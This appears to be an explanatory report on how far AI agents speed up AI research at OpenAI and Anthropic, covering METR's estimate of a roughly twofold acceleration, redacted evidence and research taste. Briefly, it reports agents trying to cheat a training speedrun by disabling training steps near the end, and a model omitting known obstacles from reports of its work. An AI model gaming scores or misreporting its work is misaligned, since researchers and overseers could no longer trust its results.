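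The speedrun's maintainer thought the contest could in principle use about 70% of the agents' ideas. He called one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one", but described most of the others as parameter adjustments. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

The results from Anthropic's task and the speedrun are consistent, because an agent can find dozens of known improvements in code that nobody has optimised and still find very few in code that experts have worked on for two years. Frontier laboratories have both kinds of code. Their most expensive training runs probably resemble the speedrun more, but an experiment that someone wrote last week may have many easy improvements left.

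METR's comparison didn't include the strongest models available in August 2026, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it only measured agents working alone. A person who knows when to use an agent might do better than either would separately.

### Research projects with a known target

Agents have also done well at reproducing published research. In the benchmark CORE-Bench, an AI system is given a paper's code and data and has to get the same results. Anthropic says that success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. Reproducing results helps a researcher who wants to build on a paper, but the right answers are already known.

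In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran all the experiments, and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

Anthropic measured how much of the gap the agents and human researchers closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, for instance, reaching 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

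The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, but that is partly what makes them useful. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, the researchers' week of work would have cost around $12,000 in wages, so the agents achieved much more for a similar amount of money. It isn't clear how far the researchers would have got with another month.

This result is stronger evidence than a coding test, because the agents had to decide what to try. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always tell whether a change had helped. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. A method that works very well in a small test can work poorly in a large model, and finding out why is a large part of AI research.

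### Ordinary tasks at OpenAI and Anthropic

Records of everyday work avoid some of these problems, because researchers hand agents whatever they need done. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

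In the same data, agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. An intervention might be a one-line answer to a question or a rescue of the whole project, so this figure doesn't measure how much work people still had to do. Agents also rarely did high-level planning.

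The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's success rates exclude tasks with an uncertain outcome. For example, if 40 tasks out of 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50%, but the real one could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical. He read OpenAI's data as showing that the length of task agents could complete unaided 80% of the time had stayed near 15 minutes. Agents could still have improved a lot on longer tasks. They might fail at a fifth of short tasks because the request was vague or they lacked access to a file, and a more capable model wouldn't necessarily fix that. But if a researcher has to check every result, those failures still take up their time.

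OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) in November. It estimates that between March and October, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied widely by type of task. The table also includes two figures, for answering questions and building environments, from the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

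| Task | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Success rates vary similarly across broader categories of research tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

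Some of this fits what Owen's interviewees expected in 2024, when they listed monitoring training runs among the easier tasks to automate. The low figure for building environments is more surprising, since an employee at Toner's workshop said he had used AI tools to generate about a thousand. He may have had to correct many of them, or OpenAI's researchers may ask agents for harder ones.

At these rates, OpenAI's agents would have a 50% time horizon of around two or three hours on the company's own research, far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they involve different models and OpenAI estimated how long the tasks would take a person. But real tasks are also messier, because a researcher's request often leaves out things a colleague would know, such as which cluster is unreliable or why the team abandoned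 a similar idea.

The trend is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*, 2026). The figures would overstate the models' improvement if researchers have learned to avoid requests that agents handle badly, and understate it if researchers now delegate harder tasks of the same length.

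Anthropic reports higher figures. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks that staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation, and in about two hours Claude found the debugging setting that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

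Claude itself judged these sessions, so the 76% is less convincing than if people had judged them. Claude counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The tasks also came from across the company's coding work, so they may have been easier to define than OpenAI's research tasks. The crash, for example, was hard to explain, but anyone could see when it had stopped.

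### What OpenAI's "High" rating means

On the day of its November report, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to receive a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, a model earns this rating if it helps researchers, relative to 2024, about as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. This is well short of fully automated AI research, which falls under the next level, "Critical".

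The threshold is still meaningful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models met it in July. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI assessed alongside Astra in November, didn't meet it either.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the five tests in OpenAI's assessment in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*:

- finding out why a failed OpenAI research experiment went wrong, from its code and logs
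- writing a kernel that runs faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip and gives the same output
- reducing the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy, as in the NanoGPT speedrun
- improving an already trained model at a particular task, with a fixed budget of time and compute
- training a machine-learning model on competition data, with a score based on examples it hasn't seen.

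Each test has a known answer or a numerical score, and none requires the model to decide what is worth researching. Mowshowitz doubts that the tests give a full picture by themselves, but thinks they are good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model. He calls the gain on the language-model training test a huge jump. That gain is a reason to expect newer models to do better than those in METR's speedrun comparison, but they might not do much better if OpenAI's test starts from code that is less optimised than the speedrun's.

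An internal poll came closer to the definition of High. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. This is strong evidence that researchers find the new model useful. But they could reasonably prefer it because it answers at once and runs in many copies, even if an engineer would do some of the work better.

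OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is a serious weakness in a research assistant. If it reports that an experiment worked but doesn't mention that half the data failed to load, a researcher may lose more time than they would to an obvious failure.

### Why agents do best with a score

Agents are strongest at tasks that can be checked automatically, because they can practise them in training and afterwards keep whatever works. But a score doesn't help much if it covers only part of the job. Code that serves models to users had the lowest success rate in OpenAI's task-level figures, even though a computer can measure its speed and compare its output with the old version's. The new code probably also has to work with several other teams' software, handle unusual requests and make sense to the engineer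 who repairs it later. An agent can pass every test and still get these things wrong. Monitoring a training run involves less optimisation, but the agent has clear measurements to watch and a fairly short list of things that can go wrong.

Laboratories can extend what agents do well by writing tests for more of their work. To do this, someone has to turn a vague aim, such as making a model better at planning experiments, into tasks and scores that reward the right behaviour and are hard to cheat. This is much of the work of building a training environment, which OpenAI's agents managed without help less than a third of the time.

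## How much faster is AI research inside the laboratories?

Agents' scores on research tasks can't show how much faster a laboratory's models improve when it uses those agents. AI companies are better placed to know, but they mostly publish figures on how much of the work AI does or how productive their staff feel. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is the main attempt by outsiders to measure the acceleration.

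### Code, surveys and the work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and Google has put its own share at 75%. Both figures measure the automation of a single task. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI was labelled as the author of about 90% of pull requests, but their main estimate is that it had raised each developer's output by only about half. AI can write most of the code without saving much time if people still have to explain what they want, check the result and fix it. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it will soon stop rising even if the models keep getting more useful.

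Anthropic's figure of 80% for Claude's share of its code fits poorly with the eightfold rise in the code that the company's contributors merge each day. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that code, people would be writing 1.6 times as much themselves as they did before, which is hard to believe when they have a coding agent. Either Claude's share is well above 80% or Anthropic counts code differently for the two figures. Kwa inferred an uplift of about 2.5 from the eightfold rise, but that estimate depends on how much the extra code is worth.

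Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. They voted by adding emoji reactions to Slack messages (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a gain in one person's productivity doesn't mean the whole company speeds up by the same amount.

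A rough calculation suggests that uplift can be much larger than the resulting acceleration in research. Kwa used a conversion from Greenblatt in which an uplift of about 3.5 doubles the pace of research. If the same relationship holds for larger gains, a true uplift of 12 would make research about four times as fast, which is twice the acceleration METR found.

In an earlier survey, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude Mythos made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. It also asks how large individual Anthropic leaders believe the speed-up is, and why. These details would help because "productive" could refer to any of METR's three measures of uplift.

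In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had based its case on internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic published none of this evidence in full, and finds that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. METR thought the survey revealed little about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. In METR's first trial, for instance, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

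METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, and this objection has turned out to be important. A survey that asks whether a model can replace a researcher will miss such a speedup. Respondents would correctly answer no if AI doubled every researcher's speed but couldn't replace any of them.

Anthropic's index of the AI research that Claude leads covers more of the work than code counts do. Claude leads a task if it reaches level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where it does most of the work under supervision. Anthropic's models did the ratings. The index rose from less than 1% to 26% between February and August 2026, but a cut-off can make gradual change look sudden. Suppose a task counts as led by Claude when Claude does 75% of it, and that Claude did about 60% of a typical task in February and 70%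 in August. Hardly any tasks would reach the cut-off in February, and a good number might by August, though Claude's share of the typical task had grown by only a sixth. The index also leaves out how long the tasks take. It is good evidence that people are handing over larger pieces of research, but it can't be used to work out how much faster the research is going.

### What METR did at Anthropic

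METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did as much work as two and a half full-time people and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces METR's list of what it saw. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in the efficiency of training algorithms, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on records and interviews.

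METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, so early and recent models can be compared even if no single benchmark suits both. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most of the company's employees got access.

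Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this measure have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The scores of the unreleased models make a lasting increase in the rate of progress look more likely than a single jump. Three of these models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. Anthropic's figures from earlier in the year fit that account. The old trend rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only one point above it. A single jump would bring every later model forward by the same five months, whereas a faster rate would put Anthropic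 further ahead of the old trend each month.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They based this judgement partly on the index and partly on other evidence that outsiders mostly can't see.

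### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

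Seeing this material might not have settled the question for other researchers. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. But other researchers could at least have checked it for mistakes. Instead, the public has to trust METR's judgement, and METR itself considers this far from ideal.

METR also disclosed some problems with the process. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

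### How uncertain the doubling is

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out the choice of models and how METR built the scale. When METR varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

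The choice of scale has a large effect on how much progress seems to have sped up. Suppose a company's best model solves 50% of the tasks in a benchmark, then 70% a year later and 95% a year after that. Measured in percentage points, progress was 1.25 times as fast in the second year as in the first. If each doubling of the odds of success counts as an equal step instead, progress was about 2.5 times as fast. Neither scale is simply correct, because nobody knows how much harder the last tasks are than the first.

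METR's estimate depends on which models it includes, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The baseline may also be too low. In a summary that uncutnews.ch reposted as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says there are reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal growth rate was 20% higher than its rate in the baseline period, the estimated acceleration would fall from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.6.

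Finally, the index mostly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, treats this as an important limit but still considers METR's central finding significant. Anthropic's models could have improved twice as fast at such tasks without improving twice as fast at vaguer work, especially if Anthropic trained them more heavily on problems with automatic checks. The benchmarks are also running out of difficult tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the research-related abilities of public models are likewise becoming harder to measure as they improve.

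METR's estimate could also be too low. METR lists signs that certain growth rates have risen further in recent months, and evidence that the index has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects. METR may also have given too little weight to the further speed-up that more automation would bring.

A speedup of 1.3 to 3 times is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence. The only particular support for a figure of exactly 2 is that it is near the middle of the range METR found plausible.

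### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic is using more compute than before, but it was also adding compute during the baseline period. Steady growth would have helped progress in both periods, so it can't explain why the second was faster.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

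Given the 80% estimate, any figure for the acceleration needs a stated baseline. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as in the baseline period, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then progress without AI's contribution would be 1.2 times its old pace. Progress would therefore be twice as fast as before, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be now without AI's contribution.

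The interviews suggest that AI could speed up research by letting people test more ideas. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though METR heard of early signs that it might soon. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and the staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI.

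One reason to think AI caused the speed-up is that other explanations seem too small. METR thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends partly on growing compute. If compute didn't start growing faster, some other input must have grown a great deal, and the use of AI has grown that much. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted so long.

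The history of reasoning models makes this last point less convincing. These models learn, mostly through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI capability, some assuming steady growth and others assuming accelerating growth. It then tested how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. The paper found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which it attributes to reasoning models.

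Epoch AI had earlier found that the best score on its capabilities index grew nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Coding agents were not yet good enough or widely used enough to cause that. So a new training method can speed up progress for well over a year, and METR has only one year of data since October 2025. Another new method could have contributed to the recent speed-up. METR's estimates of algorithmic progress might help rule this out, but Anthropic redacted them.

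Epoch AI and METR found separate accelerations. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so almost all of it falls after the change that Epoch AI found. If a single index followed both patterns and rose 8 points a year before 2024, it would have risen about 15 points a year during METR's baseline and about 28 a year since October 2025. A comparison that starts in 2022 will therefore show a larger acceleration than METR found, but that acceleration will be harder to attribute to AI's work on research.

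AI is probably the largest single cause of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Training compute is a poor explanation, staff use AI for much more of their work than a year ago, and METR reached this view after seeing evidence that isn't public. The 80% figure for AI's share of the speed-up is much less well supported, and there is little public evidence against a share of half.

### Anthropic's own estimates

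Anthropic's estimates in the months before METR's assessment were lower, but not by much.

| Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026, public version | Less than 2 |
| The same report, private version | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR, from the index, November 2026 | 1.9 |
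| METR, overall judgement, November 2026 | About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

In September Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. This is compatible with METR's result, because METR's confidence interval includes both 1.5 and 1.7. The two organisations also had different data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models. A few months of rapid progress can also raise an estimate without showing that the new pace will last.

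In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just below 2 for the speedup factor. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

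Such small differences attract attention because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. Rodriguez explains that by the time Anthropic crosses the threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra later wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. METR's methods can't distinguish an acceleration of 1.9 from one of 2, although the two have very different consequences under the policy.

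Anthropic also had reasons to overstate or understate the speedup. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a company whose research is accelerating. But crossing the threshold brings costly obligations and unwelcome attention from regulators.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published its assessment, in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but it is hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase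 the risks METR is worried about.

This is a reasonable defence of keeping the methods secret, but a weaker one of redacting overall measures, since a graph of algorithmic efficiency over time needn't reveal how anyone achieved the gains. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its safety policy.

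Anthropic stated its position on the policy five days later, in a filing for its share sale. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company decided that it had met the threshold because of how fast it was progressing in general and what it thought its next models would do, not because of anything its existing models had shown. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. Because the filing is partly a forecast, it doesn't independently confirm METR's figure.

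On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced measures that will slow some of this work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The newsletter's author is sceptical because nobody outside the company can check the original date or watch how staff use a model during those 14 days. The delays will also make the index harder to interpret, since a slower rise in Anthropic's scores in early 2027 might be due to them and not to AI becoming less useful to its researchers.

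### OpenAI and Google

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and the evidence for other companies is much thinner. OpenAI has published its agents' success rates and a staff poll, but neither shows how fast its models improve. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), an outside estimate from that spring, put the speed-up of research engineering at about 1.6 times for both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Even if that gain applied to all research work, Greenblatt's conversion would give an acceleration of only about 1.3 times. The estimate predates the announcement of Claude Mythos, so it is probably too low for the autumn.

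Google's 75% is a share of code, so it has the same weakness as Anthropic's 80%. Estimating acceleration from it requires knowing how Google's researchers spend their time and how much the extra code is worth to them.

The companies' public models are an imperfect substitute for internal data. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes every developer's models, might suggest that progress has sped up less at other companies than at Anthropic, though METR offers other explanations. But Anthropic's speed-up was hard to distinguish from a single jump until METR added unreleased models. OpenAI and Google could have a similar speed-up that their published scores would not reveal.

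## Can AI judge which research is worth doing?

Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still well behind them at choosing goals. The first objection to premise 4 builds on this gap. AI might do research tasks much faster without making research as a whole much faster, because people still have to decide which tasks are worth doing.

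*TastyBench*, which tries to measure research taste in language models, uses the term for any open-ended research decision with no obvious way to find the right answer. These decisions come up throughout a project. Suppose a laboratory's model tends to forget instructions in long documents. Someone has to decide whether the problem is worth working on, then design an experiment that can distinguish the possible causes, such as training two small models that differ only in how many long documents they see. If one model scores slightly better, they have to judge whether the difference is real or noise. If five such experiments fail to find the cause, they have to decide whether to try a sixth or give up.

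### What better choices are worth

Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments a month, and one in ten turns out to be useful. If better judgement makes that one in five, the same compute yields 20 useful results instead of ten. Faster coding can't produce this gain once compute is the limit, because the laboratory can't run more experiments. The example treats all useful results as equal, which probably understates the value of judgement, since one experiment may matter more than the other 19.

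*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) similarly treats taste as the value a laboratory gets from each experiment. The rate of research is this value multiplied by the rate at which the laboratory completes experiments. In the model, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and the best in a thousand has 3.7. As AI improves, it takes over decisions from the researchers it surpasses, starting with the weakest.

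The model treats research taste separately from coding because automating coding gets experiments running sooner, which helps less as compute for experiments runs short, while better taste gets more out of whatever compute there is. The model's first stage ends with an automated coder, and its second ends with a superhuman AI researcher whose taste matches the best human's. The length of the second stage depends heavily on how fast AI's taste improves. The forecasters estimated that rate from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various other measures, but progress on those measures may be a poor guide to progress in taste.

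Kwa's forecasting model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has no separate variable for research taste. He thinks of early research taste as continuous with the planning involved in coding, and he ignores the more advanced kind. If he is right, AI will acquire some research taste just by getting better at large coding projects.

### Choosing the next step

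Small decisions are the easiest to test. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent had 24 hours on one chip for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. Normally the agent wrote one new version of its program at a time and ran it. In the experiment, it wrote 15 versions at a time, and its own language model compared them in pairs to choose which one to run. With this step, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the score it had previously reached in 24, making it 1.6 times as fast.

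A variant that could run small pilot experiments before choosing did better still by the end. Foster and colleagues also calculated what the agent would have scored if it had always known which version would do best. The pilot variant achieved about 70% of that possible gain. However, the agent was choosing between versions of one program, on scored tasks that someone else had picked.

In 2026 Anthropic tested models on less tidy decisions, using records of its researchers' work with Claude from January to March. The researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed several Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, from November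 2025, better than the researcher's 51% of the time, and those of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, better 64% of the time.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If, for example, researchers make strong moves four times out of five, these rates imply that Claude would have the better idea about 29% of the time. Claude could still be a useful adviser, as long as researchers recognise a better idea when they see one.

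The second set also shows that the judge didn't simply favour whatever another Claude had written. But the judge had evidence only of where the researcher's choice had led. Nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse detour. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments, though with so few cases each figure has a margin of error of about eight points.

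### Choosing between projects

Models seem to be worse at judging whole projects. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. Across 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would be right 77% of the time.

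The experts' lead is less impressive given how often they disagreed with each other. Before discussing the proposals with a colleague, their preferences matched those of other experts only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to pairs for which one expert, after a discussion, was confident that one proposal was much better. The experts also had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, so the results are weak evidence about the people who set the direction of a frontier laboratory. Perhaps only a few people have excellent taste, or taste helps only when the difference between two projects is large.

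### Two research projects from start to finish

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested all the parts of taste together. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to detect that a model for data in tables has become less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, and a separate allowance of chips for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and one of the original authors then graded it.

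Both authors rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done nearly all the engineering by themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the original authors' ideas.

The agents made poor choices about how to pursue these ideas. They tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ideas within hours. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches in the first 14 hours, rejected them all, and never changed direction again. It concluded that nothing in the model's internal workings would help, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

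Both agents had AI reviewers to criticise their drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws human experts later pointed out. But it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents left more than half of their credit unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, in case the first setup was the problem. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of that went on trying out hypotheses, which left little to test the best one properly. It also failed to make an original contribution.

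These results contrast with those of Anthropic's study of weak supervisors, where the agents could see from a score whether each change had helped. Here, the agents had only criticism and had to work out which points meant they should start again.

The two cases show that an agent can do the engineering for a research project and still make poor research decisions. This counts against the hope that good research judgment will come automatically with coding skill, at least for decisions about a whole project. But we can't tell from two cases how often agents fail, or how well they would do on more routine questions. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the core team disclose that they had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself explosively.

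There was no human comparison either. The original authors spent months on their papers, and a good researcher new to the question might also fail to produce an acceptable one in six days. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents didn't use all the resources they had. Some of the failures may also be fairly easy to fix. For instance, both agents exceeded the page limit, which has little to do with taste. Kirgis and colleagues also accept that AI companies might be able to speed up their research a great deal without automating projects as open-ended as these.

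### Can taste be trained?

Research taste may improve slowly, partly because researchers get little feedback on it. *Research is exploration*, an online comment about the AI Futures Model, argues that taste consists of rules of thumb learned from one's own or other people's experiments. Someone who starts a new project every six months sees only 20 results in ten years, and even those are hard to interpret because a bug can make a good idea fail. The comment adds that taste goes out of date as a field changes, so reading every textbook would be of limited help.

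The reply is that an AI system can learn from far more experiments than any person. If a small experiment takes an hour on one chip, a thousand chips can produce 24,000 results a day. AI companies also have records of their staff's past experiments. Foster and colleagues used such records on a small scale, taking 1,000 pairs of programs from old runs and asking models which program in each pair had led to the better result. They used the pairs to test and refine their method, but a company could train models on many more pairs. Anthropic suggests that taste may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, like explaining why a joke is funny.

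This reply is most convincing for small decisions. A company can cheaply find out which of two programs trains a better small model, but it can't run 24,000 research programmes to learn which questions are worth asking. What works in a small model may also fail in a large one. Records also show only what happened to the ideas people tried, not to the ones they passed over. *TastyBench* had a version of this problem when it tested whether models could predict which of 38 published papers would gather citations fastest. The models did badly, but because every paper had been good enough to publish, the test couldn't show whether the models would recognise a bad idea.

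A company could instead train models on the verdicts of an AI judge. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the agents' reviewer was right to reject the agents' papers, and that a reliable judge of research could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. *TASTE* suggests that current models would be weak judges of proposals, though this may change soon. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Anthropic thinks future models could close the gap with people.

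On this evidence, AI will probably become good at choosing the next experiment well before it can choose a research programme. Models can learn to choose experiments from quick results, and they are already improving at it. Nobody has yet shown a training method that works for choosing research programmes.

### Leaving the choices to people

AI may not need taste of its own if people can supply it. Anthropic argues that research will keep speeding up even if Claude never develops good taste, because setting the direction is less than 10% of the work. If that share is 5%, research could go up to 20 times as fast by Amdahl's law while people still make every important choice, which is a far larger speedup than the modest version of the argument needs.

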